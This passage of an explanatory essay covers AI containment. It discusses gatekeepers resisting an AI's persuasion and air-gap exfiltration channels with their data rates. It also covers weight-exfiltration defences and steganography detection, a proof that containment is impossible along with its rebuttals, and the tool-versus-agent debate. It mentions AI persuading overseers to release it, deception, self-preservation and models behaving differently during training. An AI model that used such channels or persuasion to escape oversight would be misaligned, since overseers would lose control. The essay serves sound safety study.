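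Lemoine resembles a gatekeeper more closely than the donors do, because his job was to inspect LaMDA. But he is a single case, and nobody knows how many other people tested the model without coming to believe it was sentient. His belief did not free the model, because his employer did not share it.

### Rules for gatekeepers

Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to commit to refusing before the conversation starts, ask the questions instead of answering them, resist any sympathy for the AI, and never play against a friend. A laboratory could turn much of this into procedure by rotating staff and limiting how long anyone talks to the system. It could also require a delay before any release. SoundLogic's change of mind suggests that a delay would catch some bad decisions, particularly if the gatekeeper spent it talking to someone outside the conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless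 it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems could increase belief in conspiracy theories, but that later corrections reversed the effect.

These rules still leave one person with the power to release the AI. Yudkowsky listed two variants of his game that nobody had tried, one with a committee of gatekeepers and one with a gatekeeper who has no right to release anything.

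A committee protects against one person's weakness, such as loneliness, greed or a sick child. How much it helps depends on how differently its members think. In the Guillotine design, five of seven administrators must agree before the system gets more freedom. Suppose an AI has a one-in-ten chance of persuading each of them. If their reactions are unrelated, it has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of persuading at least five. If an argument that works on one works on them all, the chance is still one in ten. The AI might also convince one member, whom the others trust and who then persuades them. Separate conversations and members with different backgrounds would make both problems less likely. A committee also needs more staff and makes slower decisions, and three administrators could keep a safe and useful system confined by refusing to agree.

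If the reader has no power to release the AI, a direct request for release cannot work. Withholding that power keeps the system more useful than restricting its answers would, because it can still write at length. But the reader could carry a message out, connect a forbidden cable or lobby the people who can release the AI. Lemoine was able to tell the public about LaMDA even though he could not change Google's policy on it. Someone also has to decide when to repair the system or give it more access. If those people never read its arguments, they have to rely on test results and on readers whom the AI may already have persuaded.

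The strictest remedy is to limit the AI's output so tightly that it cannot make an argument. Yudkowsky has said he would have a decent chance in a harder game where the gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any moment, perhaps after reading only one line, though he had not played it. Whether or not he is right, at some point a message becomes too short for intelligence to help. A machine that can print only a percentage cannot plead or flatter, though it could still steer people through its predictions. The same limit would prevent it from designing a medicine.

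A narrow channel also stays narrow only as long as its owners want it to. If the machine in the locked room correctly predicted a dozen bank failures, the people reading the slips would want to know how, and they might let it write a paragraph to explain even if it had never asked to.

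## Can the isolation itself be made secure?

A gatekeeper who always refuses is no help if the system can send data out without the gatekeeper's permission. Security researchers have spent years attacking computers with no network connection, and their results give a fair idea of how air gaps fail. Theorists have also asked whether anyone could prove that a container will hold a superintelligent program.

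### How outsiders reach an isolated computer

An air gap stops attacks over the internet, but staff still have to bring the machine software, data and spare parts. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that could spread on USB sticks, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites press accounts that it got in through suppliers whose computers the attackers had already infected, and through a mole working for Dutch intelligence.

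A sealed AI can still be attacked through the data that someone carries in on a disk each morning. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, treats incoming data much like hardware, because either can carry an attack from further up the supply chain. It would require companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated checks and human reviewers had cleared it. The draft lists among its open problems that even the best available checks would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

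### Signals across the gap

Stuxnet could do its damage without sending anything back, but a thief or an escaping AI needs a way to send data out. *DiskFiltration* (2016), one of many laboratory studies of how this can be done, concerns an attacker who already has a foothold inside the isolated network. In such experiments, hostile software makes an ordinary component of the machine give off sound, light, heat or radio waves in a pattern that a nearby receiver can detect.

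*LED-it-GO* (2017) compares how fast earlier experiments had sent data out of isolated computers. Radio signals carried between 1 and 4,800 bits per second over roughly 5 to 10 metres. Sound reached about 15 metres but carried fewer than 100 bits per second. Hard drive noise carried 10,000 bits an hour, and cooling fan noise carried 900 an hour. The study itself used a hard drive's activity light, which carried up to 4,000 bits per second. *xLED* (2017) lists 150 bits per second for keyboard lights and 20 for screen lights. *RAMBO* (2024) reports that signals from a computer's memory carried hundreds of bits per second to a nearby receiver.

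The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists much faster results in its survey *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). One experiment with standard memory chips reached 300,000 bits per second at very close range and 100,000 through 15 centimetres of concrete. Another used only software and sent 1,000 bits per second along a power line. Purpose-built transmitters are faster still, and one pair sent 17 megabits per second through six centimetres of steel. Someone would have to smuggle such a device into the building and attach it.

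An ordinary thief has to plant hostile software on the machine, which is a large part of the work, but a hostile AI is already there because the operators installed it. It may still be unable to use these channels. An agent with a command line can run programs that affect the hardware, but a model that only turns a file of news into a percentage cannot do so unless it finds a flaw in the software around it. The AI also needs a receiver within a few metres and someone who knows to expect a message. Banning phones near the machine removes the most obvious receiver.

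### How long a leak would take

The time needed to leak data is its size in bits divided by the channel's rate. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to leak through a covert channel of 1,000 bits per second, but about 22 hours over an ordinary network connection of 100 megabits per second. A message of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take eight seconds through the covert channel.

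| Route out | Bits per second | 1,000-character message | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan noise | 0.25 | 9 hours | 1 million years |
| Hard-drive noise | 2.8 | 48 minutes | 91,000 years |
| Power line, software only | 1,000 | 8 seconds | 250 years |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 | 2 seconds | 63 years |
| Memory chips, point-blank range | 300,000 | 0.03 seconds | 10 months |
| 100-megabit network connection | 100 million | 0.00008 seconds | 22 hours |

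The model is a billion times larger than the message, so a limit on outgoing data that makes stealing the model hopeless may barely delay a short text. To delay a 1,000-character message by a year, the defenders would have to cut the total flow to about one bit every 66 minutes. Few working computer systems could operate under that limit. The slip of paper in the locked room is even more restrictive, and sending the message that way would take more than three years.

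Some valuable secrets are also small. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second at 1,000 bits per second. RAND later extended its work from model weights to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make a model work well, and warned that these can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see.

A small leak may be acceptable to a defender who mainly fears losing the weights. MIRI calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take more than three years to leak out at 5,000 bits per second. In its survey, MIRI therefore looks for defences that limit covert channels to a few thousand bits per second, which is far easier than closing them all.

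Those defences rely on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which sets a ceiling on any channel:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the maximum rate in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A metal enclosure lowers *S*, and a jammer that emits random noise raises *N*. To limit a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the defender has to make the noise about 1.4 million times as powerful as the signal. That is a large ratio, but some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion across much of the relevant range. Sound, power cables and cooling pipes need separate defences.

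MIRI estimates that the components for a full set of defences would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the computers they protect. The estimate comes from three weeks of desk research, and nobody has tested the whole arrangement. It also assumes that the opponent is a government that has signed an AI treaty and would lose badly if inspectors caught it cheating even once. A fair chance of detection gives such a government reason to hold back, but an AI that needs only eight seconds might finish before anyone responds to the alarm.

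### Limits on outgoing data

RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The fourth level adds limits on the rate of output from the place where the weights are stored. RAND recommends enforcing these limits in hardware, because at that level it no longer trusts software at critical points. At the fifth level, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network except when they are in use for customers, and strict rules prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

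The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about limiting the rate of output. Some thought it an extremely useful defence that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and severely harmful to that work. How tight the limit can be depends largely on what the system is for. A commercial service that writes a million tokens (short pieces of words) per second, at about four characters each, has to send out 32 megabits per second. Its limit can't be lower than that, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in under three days. A research machine that produces a few pages of results a day could work under a far tighter limit.

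Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 security measures aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic explained that the size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief has to move an unusual amount of data and security systems can block the traffic when they detect it. The company called its controls "preliminary" and hoped to lower the permitted rates until a thief who had already broken into its systems would still find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed. As a side benefit, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

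MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts limits of this kind, which measure only the amount and rate of communication, with network taps, which record what the machines send and can check it by rerunning the same work. A thief who has taken over a server could stay within the limit by hiding pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) studies how to detect this form of steganography.

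*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) develops a test that defenders can run after every answer, for as long as they like, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm at or below a level they choose. In trials on four models, the test quickly caught attackers who did not know the random numbers the server used to choose its tokens. Attackers who knew those numbers were harder to catch, and some who hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped detection for 250 answers.

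At three hundredths of a bit per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, or more than seven years for a service that wrote 100 billion tokens a day. Leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or some 6,400 words, which a chatbot can produce in a couple of dozen replies. According to the study, checks like these cannot close the channel altogether, because a server that answers questions has to send answers.

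### Plans for stricter isolation in 2026

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, describes what RAND's fifth level might look like in practice. It assumes the attacker is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The whole research network is air-gapped, and the weights are kept inside it in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Only approved and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave. Physical equipment limits how fast data can leave, to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. Anything too large for that channel must be moved on encrypted disks.

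This would be a heavy burden for a company that trains one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may prove impossible under their rule. They tentatively suggest that couriers carry the updates between sites once a day, and ask for better suggestions.

The people who drafted the standard consulted security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though those listed in the acknowledgements don't necessarily endorse it. The drafters want companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and they start with buildings and chips because those take years to arrange. They class an AI that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. Many of the defences against foreign spies would also work against such an AI, but this draft has no measures specifically for a misaligned AI.

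In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach its fifth security level, and that ordinary products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. By August 2026 it was more optimistic about a narrower design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that only run finished models, with one-way links between their parts and mathematically checked rules for passing data across. RAND thinks companies could build them with proven technology. Because the buildings would have fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects. It calls for detailed designs and prototypes next.

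### A proof that containment is impossible

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no procedure can reliably prevent a superintelligent program from doing harm while letting it do everything else. Their objection is mathematical, and better enclosures would not answer it. It builds on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

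Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem in every case, meaning that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

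Alfonseca and colleagues carry this result over to harm as follows:

1. Let *R* be a program and *D* its input, which for a superintelligence could be the state of the world. Suppose there is a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), uses that verdict. It blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and lets it run if Harm returns "false".
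3. Now take any computation *T* with any input *I*, and build a program called HaltHarm. It runs *T* on *I*, and when that is finished it runs a routine that harms people.
4. Running *T* harms nobody by itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm if *T* eventually stops, and does none if *T* runs forever.
5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether *T* stops. Since this would work for every *T* and *I*, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm cannot exist, and Control cannot work without it.

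Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two prime numbers, gives a concrete example of the construction. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception. A program could test the even numbers one after another and open a dam if it found an exception. Knowing for certain whether that program is dangerous would require settling the conjecture.

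To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system must be able to run any program on any input, and that at least one of its available actions harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain it in every case.

They do not claim that every program is unpredictable. They note that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app will not start a nuclear war, and that approximate methods might make a wrong verdict very unlikely. But they doubt that this everyday confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

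### Why the proof leaves room for a box

Within weeks, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It objects that the theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about the particular program they have written. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

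Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answers that designers could build one that doesn't. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a system that ran arbitrary programs for no reason would hardly count as superintelligent. CSER allows that an advanced AI may be so complicated that it is very hard to predict in practice. That is a serious engineering problem, but the halting problem does not make it insoluble.

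Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver to show how hard such questions are, but later work on it gives some support to CSER's side. A busy beaver is the very simple computer that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all those with a given number of internal states. In 2021 nobody knew whether the leading five-state candidate, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because about 40 other machines remained unsolved. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals proved that it was, and a computer checked the proof. The group had settled the question for five-state machines even though no general method can identify busy beavers of every size. However, the proof took a great deal of work, and these machines are far simpler than any AI system.

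A second reply is that a safety rule can work without judging every program correctly, by rejecting any program it fails to prove safe within a fixed time. Such a rule would block the Goldbach program and many harmless ones, but it would never approve a dangerous program as long as its proofs were sound. Alfonseca and colleagues write that there will always be some rate of error, but this rule's only errors would be rejections of safe programs. Programmers already accept this tradeoff when they use a compiler that rejects some programs that would have run correctly. The drawback might be serious for an advanced AI, because the rule could reject nearly everything useful.

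The rule also needs a precise definition of harm. Nobody has a formula for whether publishing a 97 per cent forecast would ruin a bank, since that depends on what the depositors do. A proof could establish that the machine printed a whole number from 0 to 100, but not that the number was safe to publish.

But blocking a channel requires no judgement about harm. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy stops its harmful actions and permits the rest. Someone who unplugs a network cable stops harmful and harmless messages alike, without having to predict either. A timer that cuts the power after an hour works on every program, even those whose behaviour nobody could foresee. The proof depends on this sort of isolation. In its fourth step, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that running *T* can harm nobody, because a Turing machine, the idealised computer in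 the theorem, has no contact with the outside world.

The theorem matters more when people want to release the system, let it act on its own or follow a long plan it has written, because they then have to judge whether the result would be harmful. It supports the case for narrow channels at least as well as the case against them, since a system that can output only a percentage leaves people far less to judge.

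Yampolskiy (2020) is more pessimistic in *On Controllability of AI*. He concedes that people can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program line by line, but he is concerned with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. A proof about one version may not apply to the next. He regards boxes as temporary measures at best and argues that partial safety is worth nothing when human extinction is at stake.

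The possibility that an AI will rewrite itself is a strong objection to proofs about the AI. It is a weaker objection to proofs about the container, because these can hold for any program inside, including a rewritten AI, provided that the AI cannot also rewrite the container.

### What formal verification covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example in isolation software is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart and controls what each may use. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified, which took about twenty person-years. A later proof showed that a suitably configured seL4 stops information from passing between programs that are supposed to be separate. This is close to what Lampson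 wanted from his trusted supervisor, although the proof does not cover signals that a program sends by varying its timing.

These results hold for any program running on top of the kernel, including a superintelligence. They were feasible because the kernel is so small. The software that normally runs AI models is far larger and changes constantly, so Guillotine and RAND's secure data centres both give the critical work to a few simple components that people might be able to verify.

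A proof about software also assumes that the hardware behaves as described. That description leaves out fan noise and radio waves from memory chips, so a perfectly verified kernel could still run on a machine that leaks data through either. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the isolation of the AI's memory depends on protections in a separate chip, and that the makers of such products do not promise to withstand physical attack. They also warn of operations that are each permitted but together let data out. RAND's fifth level calls for formal verification of key hardware too, but someone still has to check that the factory built the chip the engineers verified.

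Inspectors can open up a sample of machines to look for hidden parts. MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one altered machine as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the fraction of machines altered and *n* is the number inspected at random, assuming that inspectors never overlook an alteration. If one machine in a hundred is altered, 300 inspections would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If only one machine among 10,000 is altered, 300 inspections would find it only about 3 per cent of the time, and one hidden transmitter is enough to send a short message.

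The proof does not cover people either. Thiergart and colleagues would let nobody enter the most sensitive areas alone and require two people to approve critical operations. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign agent without a government's help. An employee whom the AI has won over poses the same problem, and a background check before hiring would not reveal it.

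Configuration is a more ordinary weakness, because a kernel such as seL4 enforces whatever permissions its operators set. If an engineer gives the AI's program access to a network card to fix a fault, the kernel will let the program send data through it, as its specification requires.

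## Why are today's systems connected, and could one that only predicts compete?

AI companies now connect their systems to networks because they sell agents that work in browsers, code repositories and office software. These agents would be of little use without access to those tools. A system that only predicts would have to compete with them for customers and computing power.

### From answers to actions

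OpenAI wanted software that could operate a computer long before it had a chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* traces this work to Universe, a training environment from 2016, and to the 2017 paper "World of Bits", which concluded that agents were still far behind people.

In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that could send search queries, follow links and quote passages before it wrote an answer. Users still received only text, but the model now chose what to read. The plugins that OpenAI announced in March 2023 let ChatGPT call on other companies' services, for example to look up flights or fill a grocery basket. The model could then affect those companies' computers, but only through connections they had set up for it.

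Anthropic removed the need for such special connections in October 2024, when it released a test version of a feature called computer use. Its model Claude received pictures of a screen and responded with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, which let it operate programs designed for people. In January 2025 OpenAI's Operator did much the same inside a web browser but handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. ChatGPT agent, released that July, combined the browser with a research tool and a command line. A single system could then find figures, write a program to analyse them and enter the result in an online form. By 2026 OpenAI's Dots were using apps on people's behalf, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code could edit and run programs over many steps.

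### Why developers connect their systems

Customers pay for finished tasks. An excellent letter requesting a refund is of limited use to someone who still has to find the right form, attach the receipt and chase the reply. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that the laboratories are interested in agents because they make business sense and users want them.

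An agent can also find information that nobody thought to give it. The machine in the locked room has to forecast a bank failure from whatever staff put on the disk. An agent with the same question could read the bank's accounts, notice an unusual loan, look up the borrower and find that it has stopped paying its suppliers. Each search depends on what the previous one found, so staff could not prepare the right disk in advance without copying a large part of the web.

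A sealed system could print requests for documents and let staff fetch them, but the requests would become an output channel. A 50-character search query takes 400 bits, about 60 times as many as the daily percentage. Choosing from a catalogue of 1,024 stored documents would take only ten bits per request, but the catalogue would have to contain what the system needed.

Practice with tools also improves the model. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a vast amount of text and can manage a basic version of a task, then trains it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. According to The Decoder, the company gives the model difficult tasks and a set of tools but no instructions on when to use each one. Casey Chu, who worked on ChatGPT agent, said the team would "lock it in a room" and let it experiment. Graders only have to judge the final result, which is much cheaper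 than collecting thousands of human demonstrations of every click. OpenAI can train agents this way on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. Chu guessed that the training used roughly 100,000 times as much computing power as the 2017 work.

The last of these reasons is the easiest to reconcile with isolation. A model can practise on a stored copy of the web, as OpenAI's frontier models have done since October 2026, but an agent that books actual flights has to connect to the airline's systems.

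### The case for tool AI

Holden Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) that a powerful AI need not act at all. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He objected that the institute was trying to design a safe agent and had neglected a safer alternative, which he called tool AI.

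His model was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores each one and displays the best, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in one step:

1. Both calculate which action *A* would do most to increase some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*.
2. The tool then explains *A* to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives. The agent carries out *A*.

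If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought the steps could be separated in nearly all existing software. He also distinguished a tool from the usual idea of an oracle, which he took to be an agent trapped in a box. A tool has no aims for the box to frustrate, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users.

Karnofsky put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90 per cent if the institute built a powerful agent with what it believed were safe goals, even if 100 of the world's most capable experts had checked the argument for its safety. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them in stages. With a tool, by contrast, people could examine its reasoning and try out its proposals one at a time.

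Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool would have to collect data itself. He suggested that it could treat its data as fixed and explain what other information would help and why. People could then approve these requests, and stop reviewing particular kinds of request once they had proved safe.

Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied the same year that the second step was much harder than it sounded. The full explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a search through billions of positions. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, but people could not confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. The program therefore has to select what to show them. If its designers score it on how much people like the plan, it will search for plans that sound good. If they score it on how well people understand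 the plan, it may favour plans that are easy to explain over plans that work.

This reply weakens Karnofsky's point about deception. A system with no motive to deceive can still produce a misleading explanation if its scoring rule happens to favour one. Google Maps avoids the problem because a driver soon finds out whether a route was slow, and a bad route wastes only a few minutes. People using a plan to reorganise a country's banks would get no such warning.

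Yudkowsky also doubted that most software gives advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of telling workers how to move their arms. People overlook such programs, though they far outnumber the ones that consult people.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that an honest tool, when asked for a plan, may recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. The best plan makes good use of all the owner's resources, and the AI itself is one of the most powerful. The owner can refuse, but would be going against expert advice.

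### Gwern's argument from competition

The essayist Gwern Branwen accepts that tools might be safer but expects agents to displace them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

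Here *p* is the share of the time that the improved part originally took, and *s* is how many times faster it has become. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, *p* is 0.5. Even an infinitely fast program could then at most double the system's speed.

The pressure to remove the human grows as the AI improves. Suppose a report takes an AI nine hours to write and a person one hour to check. Skipping the check would save 10 per cent of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it finishes in under six minutes, and the check takes 92 per cent of the total time. A competitor who skips it can deliver the report twelve times as fast.

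Human checks may also become less useful. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people and computers play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, sometimes a click on the wrong square, and people came to contribute little beyond preparing openings.

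Gwern's argument about intelligence is that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions, because choosing actions helps a system learn. An agent can decide which data to study, how long to think about a hard case and which experiment to run next. Researchers who analyse a medical trial's results as they arrive, for instance, can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

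The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when action is useless, and it doesn't show how large the advantage is. An agent that is 1 per cent better at forecasting bank failures might not be worth the risk of connecting, but one that is twice as good would be hard to resist.

### How the prediction has held up

The economic half of Gwern's argument has held up well. OpenAI offered outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and within weeks someone had connected it to a command line. This was possible because, as Karnofsky rightly said, recommending an action and carrying it out are separable steps. Anyone who has the tool's recommendation can write the few lines of software that carry it out.

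In 2023, people who revisited the debate still disagreed about who had won. Language models were far more general than the tool camp had expected, but they rarely pursued anything for long. One participant promised to concede if, five years later, the leading systems still amounted to autocomplete and nobody had agreed to hold agents back. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, two years into that period.

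The evidence on intelligence is less favourable to Gwern. Issa Fulford, another member of OpenAI's team, told interviewers that a model must already manage a basic version of a task before reinforcement learning can help. She described the data for reinforcement learning as "minuscule" compared with the text used earlier in training. Most of the model's general knowledge therefore came from predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how a developer would train a tool. Some of Gwern's critics conclude that prediction provides most of a system's ability and that agency adds comparatively little. If they are right, a developer could stop at prediction and still keep most of the intelligence.

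A model that only predicts human text may not be a pure tool either. Gwern thought the risk that a tool might learn dangerous planning habits was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, imitated agents. People write about their plans, their grudges and their wish to stay alive, and a model that predicts their writing has to reproduce these things.

Amdahl's law can also favour tools. If an AI proposes a drug and the trials take five years, a day of human review adds about 0.05 per cent to the total. Review would also add little to the time needed to build a bridge or change a law. Agents have a large advantage where the AI's work and its approval take up most of the time, as in software and trading, and a small one where slow physical processes do. Mistakes also tend to do more harm in the slow cases, and in 2025 OpenAI was still warning users not to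 rely on ChatGPT agent for critical tasks.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

The disinterested predictor is part of a larger design from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls this design the Scientist AI and divides it into a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the data, and a question-answering system, which combines the theories' predictions.

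Suppose the evidence makes it 30 per cent likely that a bank's property loans are going bad. The bank has a 40 per cent chance of failing this month if they are, and a 2 per cent chance if they aren't. The system estimates the overall chance of failure as 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 2, or 13.4 per cent. A system that kept only the most likely theory would answer 2 per cent and leave out most of the risk.

The theories can also guide the search for evidence, which partly answers Gwern. If both theories predict the same deposits next week, an audit of the property loans can still distinguish between them. The system can rank possible audits by how much each would reveal, and people can decide whether to order one. An agent would probably get the evidence sooner, but the difference might hardly matter in a laboratory where each experiment takes a month.

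*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also claims that more computing power should make the Scientist AI safer, because its training has a single best solution and extra computing brings the system closer to it. If true, this would be a significant commercial advantage, because in experiments the paper cites, current models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

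LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio set up to build the Scientist AI, says agency rests on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). An air gap and a narrow output channel reduce only the affordances. The Scientist AI is meant to have few affordances and no goals, so that developers can raise its intelligence without making it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with older work on oracles, which tried to contain a superintelligence that already had goals. They want to "train the AI within the box" so that it is unlikely to acquire any.

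Their predictor can also give reasons. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate claims, such as "the bank's largest borrower has stopped paying", and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Someone who read "13 per cent" could then see whether the estimated risk came from loans or from rumours. Giving reasons widens the output channel, so the safety of this version depends more on the system having no goals.

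Several parts of the design are unfinished. Bengio and colleagues say what the software that sorts text into facts and claims must achieve, but do not supply an algorithm. Outside science and mathematics, the data consist almost entirely of claims, so the predictor must learn to judge truth there by inferring which underlying facts would best explain what people said. Experiments will have to show whether this works. Even a perfect predictor would know only what its data imply, so it could, without any deception, miss a danger that the data do not reveal.

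### Checking agents instead of replacing them

The Scientist AI might not have to outperform agents if it can supervise them. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability *p* of a specified harm with and without the action. A guardrail would block the action if it raised the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a chosen threshold.

Suppose an agent that runs a bank's payment system proposes an update that would raise the chance of a serious failure that day from 0.1 to 2 per cent. The log-odds of failure would rise by about 3, so a threshold of 2 would block the update. The same threshold would allow an action that raised a risk from 30 to 60 per cent, because the log-odds would rise by only 1.25. The rule therefore suits disasters that are normally very unlikely, which are the ones that most concern Bengio and colleagues.

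An automatic guardrail also avoids the delay in Gwern's economic argument, since the agent no longer waits for a person. But the guardrail would need considerable skill, because foreseeing the harm in a long, unfamiliar program may be almost as hard as writing it. The agent might also learn to describe its actions in ways that make the guardrail underestimate the risk. The formal safety case does not cover deliberately misleading queries, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the case does not cover larger agents built on top of the predictor either.

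LawZero has so far published theory and early experiments. It began work in June 2025 and presented itself as a response to signs of deception and self-preservation in frontier models. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and named drug discovery as one possible use. It published its safety case in July 2026. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which it needed to train and test the core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

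Its research page lists papers but no released model. One paper reports that language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal calculations, and could learn to tell two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers sometimes use one of these kinds during training, so a model might be able to detect that it was being trained and behave differently. This would be a problem for anyone who judges a system, connected or not, by how it behaves in tests.

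In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (July 2026), Patriquin described LawZero as a humble non-profit with the feel of a start-up. Nobody appears to have trained a full-sized Scientist AI, so it is not yet known how one would compare with a commercial model.

### When the predicted author is dangerous

Language models already predict text, so a developer could try to use an existing one as a predictor. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examine this option in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). The user describes a situation and asks what text would appear in it, such as a paper from 2040 that explains how to cure a certain disease.

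The model then has to predict who would have written such a paper. If it predicts that AI systems will do most of the science in 2040, it will write the paper as an AI would. If it also predicts that this AI will be hostile and deceptive, an accurate prediction will contain the deception. The predictor could produce a dangerous document even with no aim of its own.

Suppose the predictor gives a 1 per cent chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists. Suppose also that a certain brilliant paper is 50 times as likely to appear in a world with such an AI as in a world without one. If the user asks for that paper, the chance that it comes from a world with the hostile AI rises to about 34 per cent. For an ordinary paper that is twice as likely to appear in such a world, the chance would be about 2 per cent.

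*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this danger simulation risk. To get more impressive work, users generally have to describe a less likely situation, which increases the risk. But if the predictor's estimated probability that a hostile superintelligence exists is much less than 50 per cent, users may still do far better by asking it to predict a world in which things go well, and copying the plan that worked there, than by hoping for the best.

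An air gap does not help with simulation risk, because the danger is in the text the operators asked for. A narrow output channel helps more, because an answer given as a percentage cannot contain a persuasive paper with a hidden flaw. The Scientist AI tries to avoid the problem by judging claims instead of imitating the people who made them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it might still explain its data by supposing that a hidden schemer was behind the data, and they rely on their argument about coordinated errors to address this.

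### Work that fits a narrow channel

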